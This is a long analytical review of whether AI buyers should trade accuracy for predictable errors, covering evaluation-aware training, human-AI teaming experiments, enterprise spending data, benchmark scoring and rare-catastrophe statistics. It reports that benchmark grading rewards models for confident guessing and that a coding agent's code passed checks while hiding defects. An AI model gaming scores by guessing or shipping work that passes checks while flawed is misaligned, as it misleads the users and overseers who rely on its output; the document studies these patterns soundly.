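Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the trade that the advocates propose, because they train the system's behaviour to suit its predictor. They worked with simple video games and simulated robots. A program called the evaluator watches the system in a few short trials, much like a driving test, and then forecasts its score from other starting points. Training maximises

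average score − β × mean squared forecast error,

where β sets how much predictability matters.

If the evaluator stays fixed, raising β, the weight on forecast error, can never increase the best system's average score. The best system under a higher β has an equal or smaller forecast error than the best one under a lower β. If it also scored higher, it would already have been the better choice under the lower β. The experimental results fit this argument. With a frozen evaluator, forecasts improved in all three games as β rose, and scores fell.

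The loss in performance nearly vanished when the team trained the evaluator along with the system. In three robot simulations, the system's scores were 105.2%, 100.0% and 99.9% of those from standard training. The forecasts were more accurate than those of three standard methods in two of the simulations and slightly less accurate than those of the best method in the third.

The evidence that the systems themselves became more predictable is weaker. In a separate navigation task, Deshmukh and colleagues applied the standard forecasting methods to the specially trained system. The best of these had an average error of 1.97 on that system and 2.11 on the ordinary one, while the new evaluator's error was 1.65. Most of the gain in this task therefore seems to have come from the evaluator. The experiments also concern average scores in games, so they provide little evidence about whether a language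 model's individual failures, let alone its worst ones, would become easier to forecast.

### When the trade is real

For question answering, developers and users can avoid much of the trade between accuracy and predictability. A developer can train confidence separately from the answer, and a user who can afford repeated runs can reduce randomness by taking the most common answer. A buyer offered a less accurate model because its confidence is more reliable should first ask whether anyone has tried these methods on the more accurate one. However, most of the training experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the loss of accuracy could be smaller or larger for the largest models.

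Agents whose actions can't be undone are more likely to face a real trade-off between accuracy and predictability. Once such an agent has acted, it's too late to vote among several attempts or to state its confidence. Random error also makes up the largest share of total error in long sequences of actions. If an agent's random failures are scattered over ordinary tasks, no predictor can identify them in advance. A less accurate agent with less random error may then be the better choice, as long as it isn't consistent only because it always fails.

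Predictability can also require giving up accuracy when the predictor can't change with the system. A regulator's fixed test is one example, and human users are probably another. People learn an AI system's habits, but a developer can't retrain them with every new version, so making a system predictable to them may reduce its accuracy, as making one predictable to the frozen evaluator did.

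## Experiments with people: whether users can make use of predictable errors

The case for the predictable system depends on its users learning where it fails and acting on that knowledge. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether users do this, mostly with made-up systems or language models that are now several generations old.

### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play a factory game. Objects came down an assembly line, and an AI system named Marvin labelled each one as defective or sound. The worker could accept Marvin's label or press a button to compute the right label. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing the label earned nothing. These payoffs amount to a severity of 5, so accepting makes sense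 only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed. One worker's Marvin failed on small circles. The worker first distrusted it only on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came before about round 45. After realizing that Marvin failed on small circles of both colors, the worker made no more mistakes.

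Each version of the game had 25 workers. They earned more when a single rule, such as "red squares", described Marvin's failures than when two were needed, such as "red squares or small circles". Earnings also tended to fall when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more patterns to consider.

Randomness was a bigger obstacle. In some versions Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects in a problem group and never outside it, and the share of workers who chose correctly rose over time towards 100%. In another version it failed on 85% of the problem group and 15% of everything else, and the share stayed near 50%. A worker who knew the pattern could have been right at least 85% of the time by computing inside the group and accepting Marvin's answer outside it. Random errors therefore explain a fall to 85% at most, and the rest of the fall happened because workers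 hadn't learned the pattern. A simple program with enough past rounds would easily detect the difference between 85% and 15%.

This is the best experimental support for the predictable system, but the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, and those workers may have included people who tried to learn the pattern and couldn't. They also draw their main conclusion from systems of equal accuracy, which supports only the weaker claim that predictability is preferable when all else is equal. They suggest that a negligible loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if it helps the team, but the experiment doesn't show how large a loss would be worth accepting.

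### When an update moves the errors

The same group studied what happens when a developer updates a system that people are used to, and published a short version of the work as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). It found that a more accurate update can make the human-AI team perform worse if it introduces errors on tasks where users have learned to trust the system. The group measured compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right.

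The factory game's payoffs show how large the loss can be. Suppose the old Marvin fails on 20 of 100 objects, all in a group the worker knows to avoid. The worker accepts the other 80 labels and earns $3.20. An update then cuts the failures to 15, but all 15 are among the objects the worker accepts. If the worker doesn't notice the change, they gain $2.60 and lose $2.40 on the next 100 objects, for a net 20 cents. If all 15 failures had been among the old 20, the worker could still have earned $3.20 with the same strategy.

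Because firms replace their models so often, users of the most accurate system may never have enough time to learn its failures. But the predictable system has to be updated too, and it loses its advantage if an update changes where it fails. Bansal and colleagues recommend training each new version to avoid new errors on tasks the old one handled correctly. A buyer who relies on people's knowledge of a system needs the seller to commit to this, or needs the right to keep the old version.

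### Whether the most accurate system is the best teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied the trade directly, but with simulated users. The simulated user accepts a recommendation when the system's confidence is above a cut-off based on costs, and otherwise does the task alone. In the main test, the user never makes a mistake. The researchers trained systems to maximise the team's expected score and compared them with systems trained in the standard way for accuracy. They used two types of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones covering credit, reoffending and hospital deaths.

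The expected score, which gives extra credit for confidence in right answers, rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The reward from actual outcomes fell in nine, including all eight that used real data. The trade worked best on an artificial dataset designed to illustrate it, where the simpler model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3% while the team's actual reward rose from 0.593 to 0.654 per task.

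Some of the gains in expected score also brought no real benefit. On one set of credit data, the retrained system was never confident enough for the user to accept its answers, so the user did every task and earned 0.5 each time, compared with about 0.57 with the original system. The scores for the reoffending data follow the same pattern. These systems were predictable, as a system that always fails is, but that didn't help the user.

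When the severity was raised from 4 to 12, the simpler model's gains in expected score shrank on three of the six datasets, falling to zero on the hospital data, and grew on the other three. The study therefore proves that the most accurate system need not be the best teammate, but it doesn't show that giving up accuracy helped on any real dataset. Its simulated user also applied the right cut-off every time, which most people would not do.

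### Guessing from a few answers

People seldom get hundreds of rounds of feedback before they decide what to use a chatbot for. They try a few questions and generalise. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example of how this can make a better model do worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. If users correctly limit the weaker model to arithmetic but trust the stronger one with all three subjects, the stronger model will make more mistakes. With 100 questions in each subject, using the weaker model avoids 100 hand-overs. Using the stronger one avoids 300 but leads to 100 missed failures, so it is the worse choice if a missed failure is more than twice as bad as a hand-over.

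To find out how people generalise, the team collected 18,972 judgments on Prolific, an online survey platform. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. For most random pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

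The team then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to imitate these revisions, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight real models. The table shows how well those estimated expectations matched the results of three of the models. Higher scores are better, and wrong answers count more as severity rises.

| Model | Severity 2 | Severity 10 | Severity 20 | Severity 100 |
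|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at a severity of 2 and worst at 100. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. For example, respondents who saw Llama-2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong.

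The reversal is less damaging to accurate models than it appears. The score is an average weighted by severity, so at a severity of 100 it depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong, and hardly at all on how many wrong answers there are. On questions that the model got wrong, people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success and Alpaca about 61%. If GPT-4 failed on 200 questions in 1,000 and Alpaca on 600, the same misplaced trust would do about three times as much harm with Alpaca. The gap between 62% and 61% could also be due to chance, since each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions.

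The firmer finding is that people were no better at spotting the strongest model's failures than the weakest model's. This weakens the case for choosing the more accurate system and relying on people to compensate for its remaining mistakes. But it is equally a problem for advocates of predictability, because none of these models failed where people expected.

### Do models fail on what people find hard?

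In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) asked website visitors to estimate the probability that GPT-4, as first released, would answer each of 28 questions correctly. The site scored them by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Carlini's results page lists the average loss of other players, which was worse than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions. The exceptions were naming the capital of France and a standard calculus exercise. The average over all the questions was about 1.40, with some of the largest losses on tic-tac-toe and on drawing the word "hello" in text characters.

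Players could have scored this badly and still ranked the questions fairly well, because log loss penalizes overconfidence severely. A player who gives 99.9% to the wrong outcome loses 6.9, and if one player in five did so, that alone would add about 1.4 to the average loss. The players also chose to take part, and the questions may have been unusually surprising. Still, anyone deciding what to hand over at a severity of 20 or 100 depends on estimates near 95% or 99%, where overconfidence does the most harm.

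A larger study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), examined whether people can use a task's difficulty as a guide. It tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. The team asked people how hard the questions were and, in a separate study, had them judge whether the models' answers were right.

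Models failed more often on questions that people found harder, so human judgment was a useful guide. But models were rarely reliable even on easy questions, so a user who trusted a model with everything that looked easy would have missed many failures. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4's nearly perfect record on easier science questions.

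Newer models also rarely declined to answer. Early models often produced something that was obviously not an answer, whereas GPT-4 almost always gave a plausible one. People often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as hard. They checked answers reliably only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where verification is simple. Most participants weren't experts, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length, so its error rates are out of date. But its method would still work for testing whether current models' remaining failures on easy tasks are rare enough, given their severity.

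More recent evidence is mixed. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, while the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. For specialist work, an expert may therefore be a better judge of where to rely on a model than the model itself. But this trend held across groups of questions, so an expert who followed it could still miss many individual failures. In contrast, Lugoloobi and colleagues studied models' internal activations and found that what is hard for a model differs systematically from what is hard for people.

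People also judge systems by what they find easy. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system lower when it missed people who were easy to see and praised it for finding people who were barely visible. Users may therefore trust a system that fails only in poor visibility more than one that fails less often but in stranger ways. That could help them rely on the system sensibly, but ratings don't measure whether they would take over at the right moment.

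### Checking less when failures are rare

People may stop checking the accurate system because it seldom fails. In a blog post, Cook describes a dangerous middle range of reliability, in which a system fails so rarely that people stop preparing for failure even though they still need to.

Psychologists have measured a similar effect in visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people often miss rare items, and a 2013 study found the same among newly trained airport security screeners. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), which concerns AI systems that pass some of their cases to people, cites both. Research on people monitoring machines has found similar lapses. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes well-documented declines in detection as signals become rarer and people watch for longer. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned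 AI models* (2026), a review in the journal *Human Factors* found that people pay less attention to automated channels.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the supplied checks on two, and passed them but contained a hidden defect on the other two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the team had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

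Participants caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have made people relax, but the 11 tasks came from only six participants. Overall, people caught about 39% of the hidden defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. Two-thirds of the agent's outputs were faulty, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when failures are rare.

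Even a steep drop in checking may not cancel the benefit of greater accuracy. The number of missed failures is the number of failures multiplied by the share that people overlook. Suppose users catch half of the failures of a system that fails 200 times in 1,000 tasks, but only 9% of the failures of one that fails 100 times. They miss 100 failures with the less accurate system and 91 with the more accurate one. If people overlook half of one system's failures, a system that fails less than half as often will leave fewer missed failures even if people overlook all of them.

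The same effect applies to the predictable system. Its 770 unflagged tasks in the earlier example contain only ten failures, so its users have even less reason to stay alert than the accurate system's users, who face 100 failures in 1,000 tasks. Suppose the accurate system's users catch half of their failures and the predictable system's users catch 9% of theirs. If checking is free and redoing a failed task costs as much as a hand-over, the predictable system becomes cheaper than the accurate one at a severity of about 4.4 instead of 2.6. Reduced checking therefore matters mainly when failures are mild, though when they are severe it is another reason not to rely on casual checks to catch the few that remain.

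### From short tasks to years of use

Long-term use differs from these experiments in ways that could make predictable errors either harder or easier to use. In the factory game, workers learned at once whether they had been right, and Marvin's pattern of errors stayed the same. A doctor may wait months to learn that a recommendation was wrong, or never find out. But a professional who uses one system every day has far more time to learn its failures than someone earning a few dollars online, and more reason to care. Vafa and colleagues point out that people's expectations may change as they get to know language models, and their respondents saw only one answer before revising each estimate.

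In the coding experiment, participants who rated themselves advanced in Python caught 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill seems to have helped more than familiarity with AI agents, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants also caught more defects in the second half of the session, 18 of 35 compared with 10 of 36, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. This suggests that regular feedback on past failures could help, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

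*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies compare error patterns directly, even though team performance depends on people's understanding of a system as well as on its accuracy. The possible reduction in human review is large. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

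A buyer can also tell users the pattern instead of leaving them to discover it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. A worker told "Marvin fails on small circles" could have skipped the 45 rounds of guesswork. This works only if the pattern is short enough to state and remember. If a program can find the risky tasks but nobody can describe them simply, the software has to flag each one and the user has to heed the flag.

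## Market evidence: whether buyers choose capability over predictability

Even users who could learn where a system fails will benefit only if they choose that system. The market objection is that they will buy the most capable system instead. People's purchases do seem inconsistent with the worries they express.

### What users and buyers say

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI system to interview 80,508 users of its chatbot, Claude, in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. At some point in the interview, 37% said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and most of them had experienced this themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decisions.

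These people worry about errors but keep using the product, partly because the sample didn't include anyone who had given up on Claude over its mistakes. The category also mixes two complaints. A user who is tired of invented citations may just want fewer of them, which a more accurate system would provide. But a user who finds that checking every answer takes longer than doing the work is asking for predictability, because they want to know which answers to check.

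Business buyers have given inconsistent reasons for their choices. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked organisations why they moved to a new language model. The most common reason was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%) (quoted in Willison, 2024). *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 150 technical leaders for the same firm the following summer. Performance now led with 61%, ahead of price (36%) and security and compliance (22%), according to heise's *Changing of the guard*.

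Firms' priorities probably didn't change that much in eight months, so differences in the sample or the wording may explain some of the reversal. Predictability isn't among the reported reasons in either year, though a buyer who says "performance" could mean fewer unexpected failures. Only 11% of the firms in the later survey had changed provider in the previous year, while two-thirds had moved to newer models.

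Menlo's interpretation was that when models get cheaper, developers "move en masse to the best-performing one" instead of saving money by staying with older models, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, whose models were gaining customers at the time.

### What they pay for

Menlo Ventures' latest report on business spending, *2026* (2026), uses the phrase "money follows capability". Spending on AI in use rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, and the leading labs' share grew from 50% to 69%. Anthropic received 55% of what businesses paid for direct access to models, and OpenAI received 31%.

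Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56% (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). The two surveys cover different firms, dates and kinds of spending, so both could be right. But each investor found its own company in the lead, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents weren't a random sample.

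The survey gives the market objection mixed support. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were running its latest models, but many of OpenAI's were still using older ones because they worked well enough. 65% of respondents preferred an established supplier when it offered a suitable product, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Buyers evidently care about more than which model is most capable.

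Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, can see what its customers pay AI companies, so its data don't depend on self-reporting. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that four top model lines (Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of spending in October 2026, up from 67.7%. An Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents also shows enthusiasm for strong models. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports that Claude's share of businesses rose from 21% to 48% in twelve months, largely because of coding assistants.

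Buyers also pay a large premium for these models. Tunguz (2025) notes that open models cost 10 to 100 times less than closed ones but held only about 22–25% of the market on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. An objector can reasonably doubt that buyers who turn down a 90% discount would give up accuracy for predictable failures.

Spending figures overstate this preference because they give more weight to expensive models. Menlo Ventures puts open models at 4% of spending but 19% of usage. Spending also comes from very few buyers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of those are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms. The median firm in Ramp's top 1% spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall.

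Buyers have also held back from a very capable model. In August 2026, Kharazian said that adoption of Anthropic's Fable 5 had been disappointing because of its price and a requirement to retain customers' data. Сизов (2026), who reports the remark in Ukrainian in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, suggests another explanation, that Anthropic built Fable for a narrower set of uses. Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 American companies but lean towards technology firms and miss many large enterprises. Still, if Kharazian is right, buyers will pass over a capable model when they can see its drawbacks.

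### Choosing between models that guess and models that decline

These purchases don't show how much predictability mattered to buyers, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. A closer test compares models that guess when they don't know the answer with models that decline. Declining works like a warning from a built-in failure predictor, because it tells the user which questions to send elsewhere.

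Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calculates the share it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, and "guessing rate" describes it well. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

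The next table applies the earlier cost calculation to 1,000 of these questions. It counts partial answers as declined and assumes a person answers every declined question correctly. Opus 5.5's accuracy, about 65%, follows from its guessing rate and published net score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Cost at c = 2h | Cost at c = 5h | Cost at c = 10h | Cost at c = 20h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
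| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 174 | 520h | 1,039h | 1,904h | 3,634h |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 466h | 604h | 834h | 1,294h |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 541h | 604h | 709h | 919h |

Opus 5.5 is the best choice of the three only when a wrong answer is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a declined one, which hands the question to a person. Carbon is best from there up to 5 times as bad, and Argon from 5 to 24. Beyond that, having people answer every question is better than using any of the models. Argon gets 17 percentage points fewer questions right than Opus 5.5, but is the better of the two once a wrong answer is a little over twice as bad as a declined one. For factual questions, then, buyers can already make the trade the advocates propose, and it is worthwhile even when errors are of quite ordinary severity. However, a buyer's own work may look nothing like this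 quiz, and someone using Opus 5.5 could add a separate predictor of its errors.

Sales figures can't yet show whether buyers respond to the difference. In Menlo's report, which runs to September 2026, Google's share of business spending on model access fell from 21% to 9%. But Argon reached paying users only in mid-October, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026, in Chinese), and Carbon went first to a few security organisations and partners. Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class scored 30 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The lost share therefore fits the claim that buyers follow capability, but it doesn't show that anyone rejected a model for declining too often.

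Argon's first months on sale could have been a good test of whether buyers value predictability. At launch, it matched GPT-6 Astra on the overall index and cost 40% less per task with an introductory discount. On the version of the factual test then in use, its guessing rate was 15%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. If buyers valued that difference, Argon should have taken customers from GPT-6 Astra. But Carbon was announced two weeks after Argon's wider release, which will make the result hard to interpret.

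Google was willing to release Argon, which guessed very little, even though it answered 5 percentage points fewer questions correctly on this test than the company's previous non-Flash model. Carbon then gained 10 points of accuracy, but the guessing rate rose from 4% to 11%. That change is bad for a buyer with a severity of 10 but good for any buyer with a severity below 5.

### Why benchmarks reward guessing

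Most buyers can't test every model themselves, so developers compete on published benchmarks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading these benchmarks teaches models to guess. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is more than the model gets for saying "I don't know" whenever p is above zero.

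Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One declines to answer when it doesn't know, and scores 60. The other guesses and ranks higher, with an average of 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Subtracting a point for every wrong answer would change the average scores to 60 and 28. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench.

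Kalai and colleagues want the owners of the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding another hallucination test would leave the existing benchmarks rewarding guesses. Scoring made a large difference on the factual test in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra led Argon by 63% to 50% on accuracy, but only by 43 to 42 on net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The net score is still lenient, because its penalty for a wrong answer suits a severity of only 2.

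Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists this test among the nine in the company's overall index, so guessing lowers a model's overall score somewhat. A model can evidently make up the loss on other tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall despite its rate of 59%.

Kalai and two co-authors worked at OpenAI, so the company's researchers understood the problem. Yet fourteen months after their paper, OpenAI's new flagship guessed at a higher rate than the model before it, 59% compared with 50%. This seems to support the market objection, since ignorance is not a good explanation. But the rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it can rise while wrong answers become less common. If accuracy goes from 60% to 70% while the guessing rate goes from 50% to 59%, wrong answers fall from 20% of all questions to about 18%.

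### Whether anyone checks the output

The preference for capability is easiest to defend where a person or a test checks the work. Coding products and chatbots make up 76% of the market for AI applications, which Menlo Ventures attributes partly to results that buyers can verify. When an automated test rejects faulty code, the firm loses a few minutes of computing time, so severity is close to 1 and the most accurate system is normally the right choice. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, so the evidence that buyers choose capability comes mainly from work that can be checked.

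In Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026), a survey by another technology investor, 70% of enterprises also had a person deciding on or overseeing what the AI did, and only 5% expected fully autonomous systems. Such oversight can be inadequate, as the Autopilot crashes showed. But a buyer who believes that somebody will catch the mistakes has little reason to pay for the ability to predict them.

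Sellers behave differently when nobody is there to catch a mistake. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, carries passengers only inside defined service areas and has paused service in severe weather. A driver-assistance system that works on any road with lane markings can be used in more places, but the customer has to take over when it fails. Waymo has no driver to blame, so it has strong reasons to operate only where it knows how its cars perform.

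Waymo's example is good evidence against the claim that bounded products can't find customers, but weaker evidence for giving up accuracy. Waymo gives up some trips by restricting where it uses its driving system, but it doesn't choose a worse system. The restrictions also aren't a purely commercial choice, because California's permits specify the areas and conditions in which a company may operate.

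Regulators in some other fields take this choice away from buyers. Airliner makers must show that any failure that would cause a crash is extremely improbable, and American regulators clear medical devices for stated uses. A hospital can't use a scan-reading program as a general doctor just because the program scores well on an exam. These rules limit harm or use, but only sometimes require anyone to predict individual failures.

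Insurers have begun to refuse some AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among the insurers asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The main reasons people in the industry gave were that models are too opaque to assess and that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once.

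The second reason matters more for the trade, because an insurer can price a steady rate of independent failures but may not survive thousands at once. A predictable system doesn't solve this if every customer uses it and it fails for all of them on the same day. A blanket exclusion also doesn't reward firms for choosing the predictable system, because neither system is covered. Insurers would encourage the trade only if they offered cover or lower premiums to firms that could show where their systems fail.

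### What a popular choice proves

Even if most buyers prefer capability, as the objectors claim, that choice may be sensible for them and still bad overall, because the buyer doesn't always bear the harm. Naibel Benavides Leon, who died in the Key Largo crash, hadn't bought a Tesla or agreed to its warnings.

This can change which of the three models in the table a buyer chooses. For work with a severity of 10, Argon has the lowest total cost, at 709h. But if customers and bystanders bear 85% of the harm from each wrong answer, the severity for the buyer is only 1.5. The buyer's own share of the total cost is then about 434h with Opus 5.5, 443h with Carbon and 531h with Argon, so the buyer chooses Opus 5.5. Including other people's losses, the total cost of that choice is 1,904h. Compared with choosing Argon, the buyer saves about 97h and adds 1,195h to the total.

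Buyers also can't choose the more predictable model if they can't tell which one it is. Models rarely signal in their wording that they are guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and those without one 40.2%, which makes hedging a weak predictor of error, with an AUROC of 0.56. Someone who tries two models for an afternoon will notice that one answers more questions, but will have to check the answers carefully to discover that it also makes more of them up. A seller who reduces guessing may therefore lose the sale before the buyer discovers the benefit.

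There are reasons to doubt that the most popular systems are the best ones, but popularity still matters because a system protects only the people who use it, or whose doctor or driver uses it. If a predictable system prevents 80% of the harm in its part of the market but is used for only 5% of the work, total harm falls by about 4%. A failure predictor that prevents just 10% of the harm in the other 95% reduces the total by about 9.5%, more than twice as much. An advocate who wants to reduce harm soon may therefore do better by improving the systems people already buy.

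However, buyers rarely have to choose only one model. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% of companies used three or more families of models. Such a company can use the most accurate model for drafts and code, and a model that readily declines to answer for work where a mistake would do serious harm. Predictable models can therefore be available for high-stakes work without capturing the whole market.

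### What rules could change

The mildest remedy is a disclosure rule, which could require sellers to publish error and abstention rates for stated kinds of work, along with how well a predictor can separate the failures from the successes. Independent testers already publish some of this, and subtracting wrong answers shrank GPT-6 Astra's lead over Argon from 13 points to one. It is not yet known whether such figures change purchases. The reported reaction to Fable's data-retention terms suggests that business buyers respond to drawbacks they know about, but that is one case with several possible explanations. Argon and Carbon will offer a better case once both have been on general sale for some months, particularly if researchers compare reviewed work with unreviewed work.

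Disclosure does not protect bystanders, because a buyer can read the figures and still ignore other people's losses. Liability rules address this by making the buyer or seller pay more of those losses. At a severity of 10, a buyer who must bear more than half of the harm should prefer Argon to both Carbon and Opus 5.5. The slow Autopilot litigation gives limited reason for optimism about the courts. Clear statutory duties might work faster, but they should depend on harm and precautions rather than on whether a firm knew about a failure, because liability based on knowledge gives firms a reason not to look for failures.

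The public might not oppose trading some capability for predictability. In an Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and people wanted the companies to be accountable. These results show support for outside rules in general, but they are little evidence of whether people would accept a less capable assistant as a result.

Procurement rules may be the quickest to adopt, because a large buyer doesn't have to wait for legislation. A hospital group or a city can require test results on its own tasks, a cap on the error rate among the answers it accepts, and notice before an update changes where the system fails. It can also match its scoring to its severity, so that at a severity of 20 a bidder loses nineteen points for each wrong answer and none for declining. Because 1% of businesses supply most of the leading labs' revenue, a fairly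 small number of customers could give the labs reason to meet such terms. But those customers are mostly technology firms whose tests already catch many errors, so the buyers with the most influence over developers may be the ones who least need predictable failures.

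## Statistics of rare events: what ordinary errors reveal about catastrophes

The rare-catastrophe objection is that predictors trained on ordinary errors are little help in predicting the few failures that do the most harm. Arithmetic settles part of the question, because catastrophes are so rare that they can barely change the scores researchers use to grade predictors.

### Why standard scores miss catastrophes

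Suppose a system fails on 10% of tasks, and one task in 100,000 ends in a catastrophe. A million tasks then produce 900,000 successes and 100,000 failures, ten of which are catastrophic. Now suppose two predictors differ only on those ten tasks. One gives each a 0% chance of success, and the other gives each a 100% chance.

In the Brier score, no task can add more than 1 to the sum of squared gaps. The ten catastrophes can therefore add at most 10, so

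change in Brier score ≤ 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001.

For AUROC, the two predictors can differ only on pairs of a success and a catastrophe, so

change in AUROC ≤ (900,000 × 10) / (900,000 × 100,000) = 0.0001.

A predictor that misses every catastrophe can have an AUROC of 0.8400 when one that catches them all has 0.8401. In a test of 10,000 tasks, chance typically moves this score by 0.005 or more, so nobody would notice the difference.

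Catastrophes are a tiny share of the failures but can do most of the harm. If an ordinary failure does as much harm as 5 hand-overs and a catastrophe as much as a million, then about 100,000 ordinary failures do as much harm as 500,000 hand-overs, and the ten catastrophes do as much as 10 million. The catastrophes then account for 95% of the harm.

Weighting each task by its severity would correct the formula, but a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe to weight. Keeping safety out of the average, as Rabanser and colleagues do, has the same limitation.

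### How much testing is enough

If each task has a chance p of catastrophe, independently of the others, a system gets through n tasks without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

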